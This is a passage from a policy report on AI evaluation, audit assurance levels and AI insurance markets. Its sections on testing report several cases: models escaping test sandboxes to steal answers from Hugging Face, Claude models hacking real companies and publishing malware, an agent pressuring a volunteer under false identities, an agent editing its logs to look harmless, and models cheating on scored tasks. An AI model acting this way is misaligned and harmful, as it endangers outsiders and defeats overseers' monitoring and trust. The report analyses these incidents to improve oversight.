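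DSIT estimated that customers might buy between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the market was selling. This figure represents possible demand, and customers had not necessarily set aside the money. Demand was strongest in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies already pay for other kinds of checking. In those industries an AI audit is an addition to an existing budget, which is also how the AICPA hopes to sell AIUC-1.

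Certification for AI products now has several features of an established trade. Companies pay for their own certification, accounting firms have invested in the right to provide it, and customers can ask for a published standard by name. Whether companies will keep paying is harder to judge, because the first AIUC-1 certificates date from 2026 and few holders have yet had to decide whether a renewal is worth the price.

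Frontier evaluation has repeat users but few paying customers. Anthropic worked with METR on several reviews within a year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined whether AI agents inside those companies might escape control. The four competitors presumably saw value in the work, but METR charged no fee, so their participation does not show how much they would pay. If METR's donors stopped giving, the developers would have to replace the money, and METR would have to drop its rule against accepting money from them.

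Anthropic's agreement with Accenture shows that at least one developer is willing to spend heavily on outside evaluation. The agreement followed political pressure as well as commercial need, since Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators and had signed a White House accord pledging companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Other developers may make similar agreements, but one large buyer is too few to form a market, and Anthropic chose both the evaluator and the terms.

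Those terms largely determine how useful an evaluation is. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They report that developers usually grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the work takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. METR could tell readers how much Anthropic had redacted because their agreement allowed it. Another evaluator might accept a contract without that right, and readers of its report could not tell what was missing.

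## How much can an AI evaluation establish?

An AI evaluation shows what a model did on certain tasks, with certain tools and instructions. Buyers and governments usually want to know how the model will behave in use over the coming months. Boiler inspectors also had to predict from a test how a boiler would perform later, but that was much easier.

### A boiler and a model

Boiler inspectors knew what to look for. They could measure the metal and the pressure, and corrosion was slow enough that regular visits had a fair chance of catching it.

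A frontier model can fail in many ways, because the same model may draft contracts, manage a company's servers and answer medical questions. Its developer can replace it overnight. Brundage and colleagues point out that the risk can change even when the model stays the same, for example if the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Attackers also search for its weaknesses.

An AI system can also give different answers to the same request. In *The Missing Layer*, Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, quotes the chief AI officer of a New York hospital system as saying that traditional assurance works for products that give "same inputs, same outputs, 100 times out of 100".

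Testers therefore have to repeat each test, and even a long run of good results proves less than it seems to. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the *p* that solves this equation:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a model passes all *n* tests it is given, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. After passing 150 tests, the model might still fail 2 per cent of the time, which would mean 20,000 failures a day in a product that people use a million times a day. Showing that it fails less than once a day would take about three million tests without a failure, all closely resembling real use.

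Measurements of ability are also imprecise. METR reports a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. With the same relative uncertainty, a boiler that an engineer expected to burst at 100 pounds per square inch might burst at 46 or hold until 216. Even an exact time horizon would not be a safety limit, because nobody has established at what time horizon a model becomes dangerous.

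### Scores that mislead

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

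Neither figure measures ability well. The higher one counts tasks the model cheated on as successes, and the lower one may be too low because the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly.

A test can also understate ability if testers give the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. According to Brundage and colleagues, a short evaluation can miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out. Finding "no evidence" of a dangerous ability is therefore much weaker than showing that the model lacks it.

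Leaked test questions have the opposite effect. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's 100 questions without having seen the answers, but its training data included the answers to 30 of the 100. It will score about 65 instead of 50. Brundage and colleagues list this problem, known as contamination, among the weaknesses of current testing, but they do not estimate how much it inflates scores.

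In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to steal test solutions. The Decoder reports that they carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. A high score obtained with stolen answers would not have measured the ability the test was designed for, although the break-in itself was strong evidence that the models could hack.

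### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left a connection open. Neither company knew until the review, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

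The review missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of all four incidents.

| Model | What happened | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Treated them as part of the exercise, though it tried several times to abandon the task |
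| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Recognised late in the run that the target was real and stopped |

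These incidents occurred in seven runs, about one in 20,000 of those reviewed. An evaluation of a few hundred runs would probably miss behaviour that rare. But the rate was presumably much higher among runs where the connection was open and the model could not reach its intended target.

Britain's AISI had a similar incident in late July, though it had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, the model took actions outside the test that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team had noticed unusual data leaving the system,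 but nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran.

A laboratory that bursts a boiler on its own premises puts its staff at risk. These tests endangered people and companies that had never agreed to take part, so the testing itself needs rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices that it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

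- Check before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and first have the model try to escape from it under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because models are more likely to look outside the test when it can't.
- State what is in and out of bounds, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a description of the environment, which may be wrong.
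- Monitor the model throughout, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

AISI drew similar lessons. It will now require a reason for each grant of internet access and is adding live monitoring. These are sensible precautions, but a single developer wrote the list for the organisations that examine its models. By contrast, several trades agreed on the National Electrical Code, and no company could change it alone.

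Stricter containment may also make tests less informative. A model in a sealed environment with invented companies may behave differently from one with access to real websites, and it has more clues that it is in a test.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits of its models' behaviour gave no warning of misconduct this severe. None of the audits had included a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits.

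The audits also failed to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic should release. Anthropic had trained one with early exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, and the other without them. The second version did slightly worse in the audits, but by no more than results usually vary between training runs. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

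After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of an impossible cybersecurity task and recorded how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 31 and 33 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the newer models behave better in that situation. The results do not show how often the models would cause such harm in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke it and nobody knows how often such situations arise in practice.

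The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore could not tell whether they had sensibly recognised a harmless exercise or were using the simulation as an excuse. Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning when it was in fact on the real internet.

Researchers have mostly worried about the opposite problem, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2025) reviewed that argument and objected that it did not cover simple reasoning, which might be all a model needs to recognise a test.

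In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misconduct by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An evaluation done before release can't include that kind of evidence.

A model's own account of its behaviour is also unreliable. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, partly because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger clues that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and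 that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When the company tested this monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50 per cent with it removed. But hiding the reasoning would not always help. The same monitor detected the research model's attack only because the model wrote that it had caused harm.

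### What an auditor can see

Outside evaluators often have to work quickly and on the developer's terms. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI and covers events from 26 June to 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at a limited period. They still produced a 91-page analysis, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

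Short evaluations can still find serious faults. METR lists two exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks, in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses each time. It would take much longer to show that few weaknesses remained.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how far to trust an audit. The dates and costs in the table are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

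| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, through an outside connection, and some internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's inner workings, safety records, samples of logs and staff interviews, over months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
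| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, over several years | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of the hardware | Very little, though a completely new way of cheating could still succeed | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

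At AAL-1, an auditor might find that a model can write working attack code, or that a basic safeguard fails. At AAL-2, an auditor could also repeat some of the company's tests, which might reveal that the company had published only the favourable results. Neither auditor could rule out that the company was hiding a model or committing careful fraud.

The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice because few evaluators had reached even that level by December 2025. Most had only the same access as the public, assessed a model only once and paid little attention to how the company was run. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report among the first audits to reach AAL-1. In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its work there had features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and access to internal data, but it focused on the speed of research and did not cover the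 company's safety practices as a whole.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that do not yet work at full scale. To rule out a large secret training run, an auditor must be able to account for how a company's chips have been used. The auditor also needs to examine valuable models without creating a new way to steal them. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware for this purpose, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 would have to work even if a rich and determined company tried to cheat, so the paper borrows from the verification of arms treaties. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and no fund for this exists yet.

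Better access mainly keeps a company from hiding or misstating something. It would not show how a model will behave in a situation that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic had complete access to Mythos 5, and its audits still missed the problem.

### How inspection could improve the science

Early inspectors and auditors had no settled science either. Boiler inspectors worked for decades without an agreed standard, and auditors in the 1930s had trouble even defining an audit.

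Much of the missing knowledge came from inspection. Marten traced many of the boiler explosions in his records to faults in construction or repair, and Atkinson's records pointed to broken lanterns as a cause of mill fires. On this view, it is a mistake to wait for reliable AI tests before starting audits, because auditing is one way to make the tests reliable.

This argument is strong for failures that are common and easy to see. It is weaker for AI catastrophes, which would do too much harm before anyone could count enough of them to learn from. Models also change faster than boilers did, so a record may describe a model that its developer has already withdrawn. And AI failures can be harder to notice than boiler explosions. The companies that Claude broke into, for example, had not noticed.

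To learn from AI failures as Atkinson learned from fires, the industry would need incident records that identify the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools and safeguards, what it did and who was harmed. A common measure of severity would make the records comparable. In its June progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for how much it did to conceal this.

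Near misses also matter, because they are more common than disasters. When Anthropic checked its internal tests after the July disclosure, it found several faulty set-ups that models had exploited without compromising any system outside the test environment. If developers share only the cases that harmed an outsider, other testers will not learn about such faults until one causes damage.

The records also need a count of how often people used or tested each model. Ten incidents in a thousand uses would be alarming, but ten in a billion might not be. Victorian engineers argued for years about whether boilers were becoming safer, because nobody knew how many there were.

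Someone would then have to match incidents in use with earlier test results. Suppose testers rate 10 of 50 model versions as risky. If 6 of those 10 later cause a serious incident, compared with 4 of the other 40, the rates are 60 and 10 per cent, so the test is useful. If instead 2 of the 10 and 8 of the 40 cause one, the rate is 20 per cent in both groups, and the test doesn't help predict incidents.

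A good developer will fix a model that does badly in a test, so a correct warning may later look like a false alarm. The record must therefore include what the developer changed after the test, and testers should repeat the test on the corrected version. The same method could show whether good management leads to safer products. Kim and colleagues, whose framework assesses both, say establishing this link would require long-term studies across many fields.

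Boiler owners could falsify a logbook, but an AI agent can sometimes falsify its own records. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security systems. Records for this purpose would have to be kept where the model cannot change them and the developer cannot quietly delete embarrassing ones.

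## Does insurance make a technology safer, and can it do so for AI?

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to record AI failures and learn from them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, since policyholders have less reason to avoid losses that are covered. It makes a technology safer only if insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

### How insurers can reduce harm

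Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing $1 million, and a $20,000 precaution would cut that chance to 2 per cent. Without insurance the company would take the precaution, since it lowers the expected loss by $30,000. With full cover at a fixed premium it would not, because the insurer would get all the benefit.

The insurer could offer a discount of between $20,000 and $30,000 to customers who take the precaution, which would leave both sides better off, or it could refuse to cover anyone who doesn't. Either way it has to check, by inspecting customers or by refusing to pay a claim if the precaution turns out to be missing. It could also set a deductible, which is the first part of any loss that the customer pays. In this example the deductible would have to be about two thirds of the loss to make the precaution worth taking, which would leave the customer with little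 insurance.

Insurers also pay for research and lobby for safety laws. American car insurers funded an institute that crash-tests cars and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project used insurers' malpractice files to work out safer ways of giving anaesthetics. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths.

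In histories like these, the effect of insurance is hard to separate from that of other improvements. A study of American drivers that Trout cites comes closer to isolating it. Some drivers let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers, but they became 30 per cent safer after signing up.

### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of a regulator's work. Insurers estimate how much harm an activity causes, decide which safety measures are worth having and watch what their customers do. In Trout's summary of the argument, insurers gain from making their customers safer, even though a world without accidents would need no insurance. Once an insurer has set the year's premium, every accident it prevents adds to its profit. Lower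 losses also let it cut prices and attract more customers.

In reply, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) accepts that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubts that they do so reliably. Competition is one obstacle. If an insurer spends $50,000 making a factory safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the factory a lower premium the next year. Insurers may also underprice risks to win market share. Trout adds in a 2024 paper that safety advice can annoy customers and expose the insurer to lawsuits.

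A liability insurer can also save money by preventing lawsuits instead of accidents. One study found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits and did less to make workplaces fairer. The lawyers who stopped cyber investigators from sharing their findings were similarly trying to protect against lawsuits.

Even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that mutual and specialist insurers can reduce losses. The factory mutuals fit this pattern because their members gained directly from every fire they prevented.

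### Where insurance works

In a 2025 framework, Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some markets and fail in others, starting with how careful companies are without insurance. If they already take enough care, insurance can't make them safer, and moral hazard may make them less careful. Insurance can help most where companies take too little care, for example because they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, expect the government to rescue them or share a reputation with careless rivals. Trout finds less room for improvement when a product harms its buyers, who can often switch suppliers, than when an accident harms strangers.

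Whether insurers then succeed depends on several conditions.

| | Insurers tend to do well with | Insurers tend to do badly with |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | A few large companies with good records | Many small customers with varied risks |
| Risks | Large accidents with clear causes | Crime, fast-changing risks and harm that appears decades later |
| Insurers | Mutuals and specialists | General insurers with little knowledge of the trade |
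| Competition | One or a few insurers, so rivals cannot copy their safety work | Many insurers cutting prices to win business |
| Law | Clear liability that does not depend on proving fault | Liability that a company can escape by hiding evidence |

Studies of pollution insurance broadly support this. Insurance has sometimes increased the harm from frequent, minor pollution, and has at best reduced it slightly. It appears to have made companies more careful about rare, serious accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. The studies cover different countries and laws, so the comparison is only suggestive.

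Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. It has only a few large developers, and a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders. But the technology changes every few months, criminals could cause much of the harm, and the courts have barely begun to decide who is liable.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best test of whether insurers can manage a risk that is rare, new and potentially enormous. In the 1950s American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and no single insurer would risk the cost of a major accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and limited their liability. Insurers pooled their money to provide this insurance through what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

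ANI covers about the first $500 million of damage to the public. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must help pay the rest, up to a fixed amount per reactor, whoever was at fault. This is called a retrospective premium because operators owe it only after an accident. Trout and colleagues put this second layer at about $13 billion. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusted the maximum for inflation, raising it to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion for 95 reactors. A $5 billion accident would cost ANI $500 million and the operators about $47 million per reactor, so every operator has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

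Operators owe nothing beyond these two layers. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but the law only commits Congress to consider what more to do for the victims, without setting any money aside.

ANI seems to know its risks well. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge for those in worse condition. The surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports and with the industry's largely private safety index, so premiums vary with plant quality.

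Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer how often insurers expected a reactor core to suffer serious damage. The study arrived at about once in 400 years of running one reactor, while the leading government study had said once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review found that the record up to then fitted the insurers' figure better.

The insurers' rate has been less accurate since 1981. American reactors have together run for more than 4,000 years since then, so the rate implies about ten serious accidents, but there have been none. The reactors may have become safer, or the premiums may have included a large margin for uncertainty.

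If reactors did become safer, insurers were not the only cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join INPO. In one case INPO told a company's board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Insurance reinforced this system, but nobody has measured how much it added.

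Insurers also did not take on much more of the risk, despite decades of inspection and profit. Adjusted for inflation, ANI's maximum cover is not substantially higher than it was in 1957.

### Standards, audits and premiums

Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, the founders of AIUC, believe that standards, audits and insurance will reinforce one another in AI as they did in electricity. They make this case with Trout, who also works for AIUC, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Its 37 authors include people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all endorse every claim.

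In this plan, an insurer uses a standard to decide what to look for, and auditors test companies against it. The insurer charges safer companies less, which gives them a reason to meet the standard. Insurance claims later show which requirements need to change. Because the insurer pays when a certified product fails, it also has a reason to reject lenient standards and careless auditors.

AIUC would profit at several points, since its insurance requires certification against its own AIUC-1 standard. Trout and colleagues disclose this interest where they compare AIUC-1 with other standards.

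In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90 per cent wanted cover suited to generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. But companies can want cover without demanding a particular standard. UL's label spread because insurers and city inspectors across the country asked for it. No comparable group asks for AIUC-1 yet, so most of the pressure to adopt it comes from AIUC's own policies and from companies that want to reassure customers.

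No one has shown that certified agents cause smaller losses than uncertified ones. AIUC-1 requires tests every quarter, which makes its certificates more current than most. To learn whether the tests predict losses, AIUC would have to compare the claims records of companies with good and bad test results, but the market is too young to have many claims.

The price is the most difficult part. Trout and colleagues would have insurers start with this calculation:

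expected loss = average cost of a failure × chance of failure per task × number of tasks

The insurer would then adjust the result for the system's design, the industry using it and the chance that many customers have losses at once, and add a profit margin. Suppose an agent carries out 4 million tasks a year, one task in a million goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $50,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. An agent that failed half as often would save its insurer $100,000 a year, enough to fund a useful discount.

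But an ordinary test cannot measure a failure rate that low. An agent that passed 3,000 tests in a row could still plausibly fail once in 1,000 tasks, and the expected loss at that rate would be $200 million. Tests can separate a bad agent from a fairly good one, but insurers can't price rare, expensive failures from tests alone. Trout and colleagues recommend pricing by test score, but nobody has shown that insurers commonly do it for AI.

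Fire insurers have linked premiums to fire protection for a century. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies American insurers with ratings and standard policy wording, scores each community's fire protection, and property insurers charge less where the score is better. Insurers could build that system because they had many fires to learn from.

Munich Re has the closest equivalent in AI. Under its aiSure policies, sold since 2018, the insurer and the customer agree how accurate a system should be, and the policy pays if the system does worse. The link between the test and losses is reliable because the test measures what the policy insures. That link would not hold for an agent that passed its accuracy test and then harmed a stranger.

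The plan also assumes that whoever approves the customer will lose money if the customer fails. Many specialist insurance sellers are managing general agents, which choose customers and set prices on behalf of an insurer that pays the claims. Unless the agent shares the losses, it can earn more by approving risky customers, much as a lenient auditor can.

### Who insures AI now

The fullest account of the market is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom paid for the study, which recommends that governments license independent verifiers, an idea Fathom developed.

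Most cover for AI losses still comes from policies that never mention AI. If a consultant's chatbot gives a client bad advice, for example, the consultant's professional liability policy may pay because it doesn't exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that it made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers have not charged for this risk, and many don't know how much of it they carry.

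Some insurers now want to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office made three standard clauses available for excluding generative AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have applied to use AI exclusions. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. W.R. Berkley wrote a clause that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this wording, a company could lose cover for a lawsuit because the plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

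CSIS calls this a retreat, but insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. CSIS also reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks against eight types of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. This count makes the gap in coverage look larger than it is. Some combinations were never meant to be covered, such as a cyber policy paying for a broken leg, and a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that fears of uninsurable AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", and they point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims.

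A few insurers now sell cover that names AI explicitly.

| Seller | What it covers | Limits, buyers and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; ElevenLabs is a customer |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million; the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital back it |
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed level | Has insured a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself |
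| Testudo | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | Launched in January 2026 for medium and large companies |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act | An addition to cyber policies; excludes users of other companies' services, such as ChatGPT |
| CFC | AI risks within seven existing types of policy | Added in June 2026 |

These limits would be enough for many small software companies. Trout and colleagues think the largest business users will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

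Frontier developers are further from full cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors was $1.5 billion, five times that amount, and CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive can help a company save for losses, but no outsider has money at stake.

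Developers also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. A business that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover only $100,000. People and businesses without a contract with OpenAI are not bound by the cap and can still sue, but the cap leaves much of the ordinary risk with customers that cannot inspect the model.

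### Why large AI losses are hard to insure

Insurers have few past AI losses to base prices on. CSIS lists payouts and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. These are different kinds of case, so insurers can learn little about the typical loss from the range. An insurer would need many examples of each kind, and the technology may have changed by the time it has them. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete has been doubling roughly every four months.

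Insurers also see little of what their customers do. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market, insurers said they often could not tell whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business. Even a well-informed underwriter may not know how a policy applies to an agent that acts on its own. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 security officers advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue agent.

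Insurers face a larger problem when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $130 million, so it can safely charge a little over the average. Suppose instead that all the customers use one model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that harms every one of them. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. It would need to hold most of that $10 billion in reserve all the time, and customers would have to pay for the use of that capital.

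Trout and colleagues say that three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses use, and they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model until the industry can handle them. This would protect insurers but leave customers without cover for a failure they can neither see nor prevent. It could also cause disputes, because when an agent invents a refund policy, nobody can tell without detailed logs whether the fault lies in the developer's model or the business's instructions. An insurer with such an exclusion also has little reason to press developers to make the models safer.

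Some losses would exceed what any insurer could pay. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital, which also has to cover hurricanes, fires and everything else they insure. By comparison, Trout and colleagues estimate that direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States were over $10 trillion.

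### Compulsory cover and government backstops

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. Trout supports a mandate but thinks its design matters a great deal. If the law required perhaps $100 million of general AI cover from thousands of companies, insurers would exclude catastrophes, compete on price and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

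Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy cover, and only for named catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the release of a biological weapon. Each policy would have a limit of at least $2 billion, and developers could not meet the requirement through captive insurers. After talking to insurers, Trout expected premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

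Insurers would probably not sell that much coverage voluntarily, since Trout expects the market to fail somewhere beyond $500 million. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a pool like ANI if the developers did not. Either body would exist only to understand and reduce these risks. Because it would have so much at stake on a few customers, it would have to study the risks before accidents happened.

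This is a better design than a broad mandate, but it copies only part of what made nuclear insurance work. Electricity companies mostly served different regions, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and each would have to let a body owned by its rivals examine unreleased models. A mutual of five developers would also have few members to share losses, so each would owe $400 million if they split a $2 billion claim equally.

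A $2 billion limit also means that the insurer would pay the same for a $100 billion accident as for a $2 billion one. It would gain from preventing either but have no financial reason to make the larger one less severe. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible, so if a terrorist misused a model and the courts did not hold the developer liable, the insurer would owe nothing. In the 2024 paper, Trout wanted the law to settle this first by making developers liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault.

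Several proposals would add a government backstop for losses too large for insurers and the AI industry to cover. The usual argument for one comes from terrorism insurance. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards many excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Congress created a federal backstop in 2002, and insurers returned to the market. A disaster involving AI could cause a similar withdrawal, because so much of today's cover neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI.

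Trout and colleagues prefer the nuclear model to the terrorism model, which they call a straight subsidy and which may have encouraged carelessness. They want insurers and developers to pay for the first layers of losses, and the government to cover the rest in return for safety measures or premiums. CSIS also favours layers but would collect data on AI incidents before the government backstop takes effect.

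Both would have to define the event that triggers payment. A reactor accident happens at one known site under one regulator, but a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries, and they might disagree for years about whether they had suffered one event or many. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and settled with its insurers only in 2024, after a dispute partly about whether the attack counted as war.

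A government backstop can change developers' behaviour long before anyone makes a claim, even if it would cost nothing without a payout, as CSIS argues. A developer that expects the government to pay for losses above $15 billion has less reason to prevent them. The government could counter this by charging a premium that rises with the risk, but officials would need the same evidence about models that insurers now lack. Unlike insurers, officials can test for weapons-related abilities using classified information, and Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from those tests with insurers.

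## Are laws and government agreements creating demand for AI audits?

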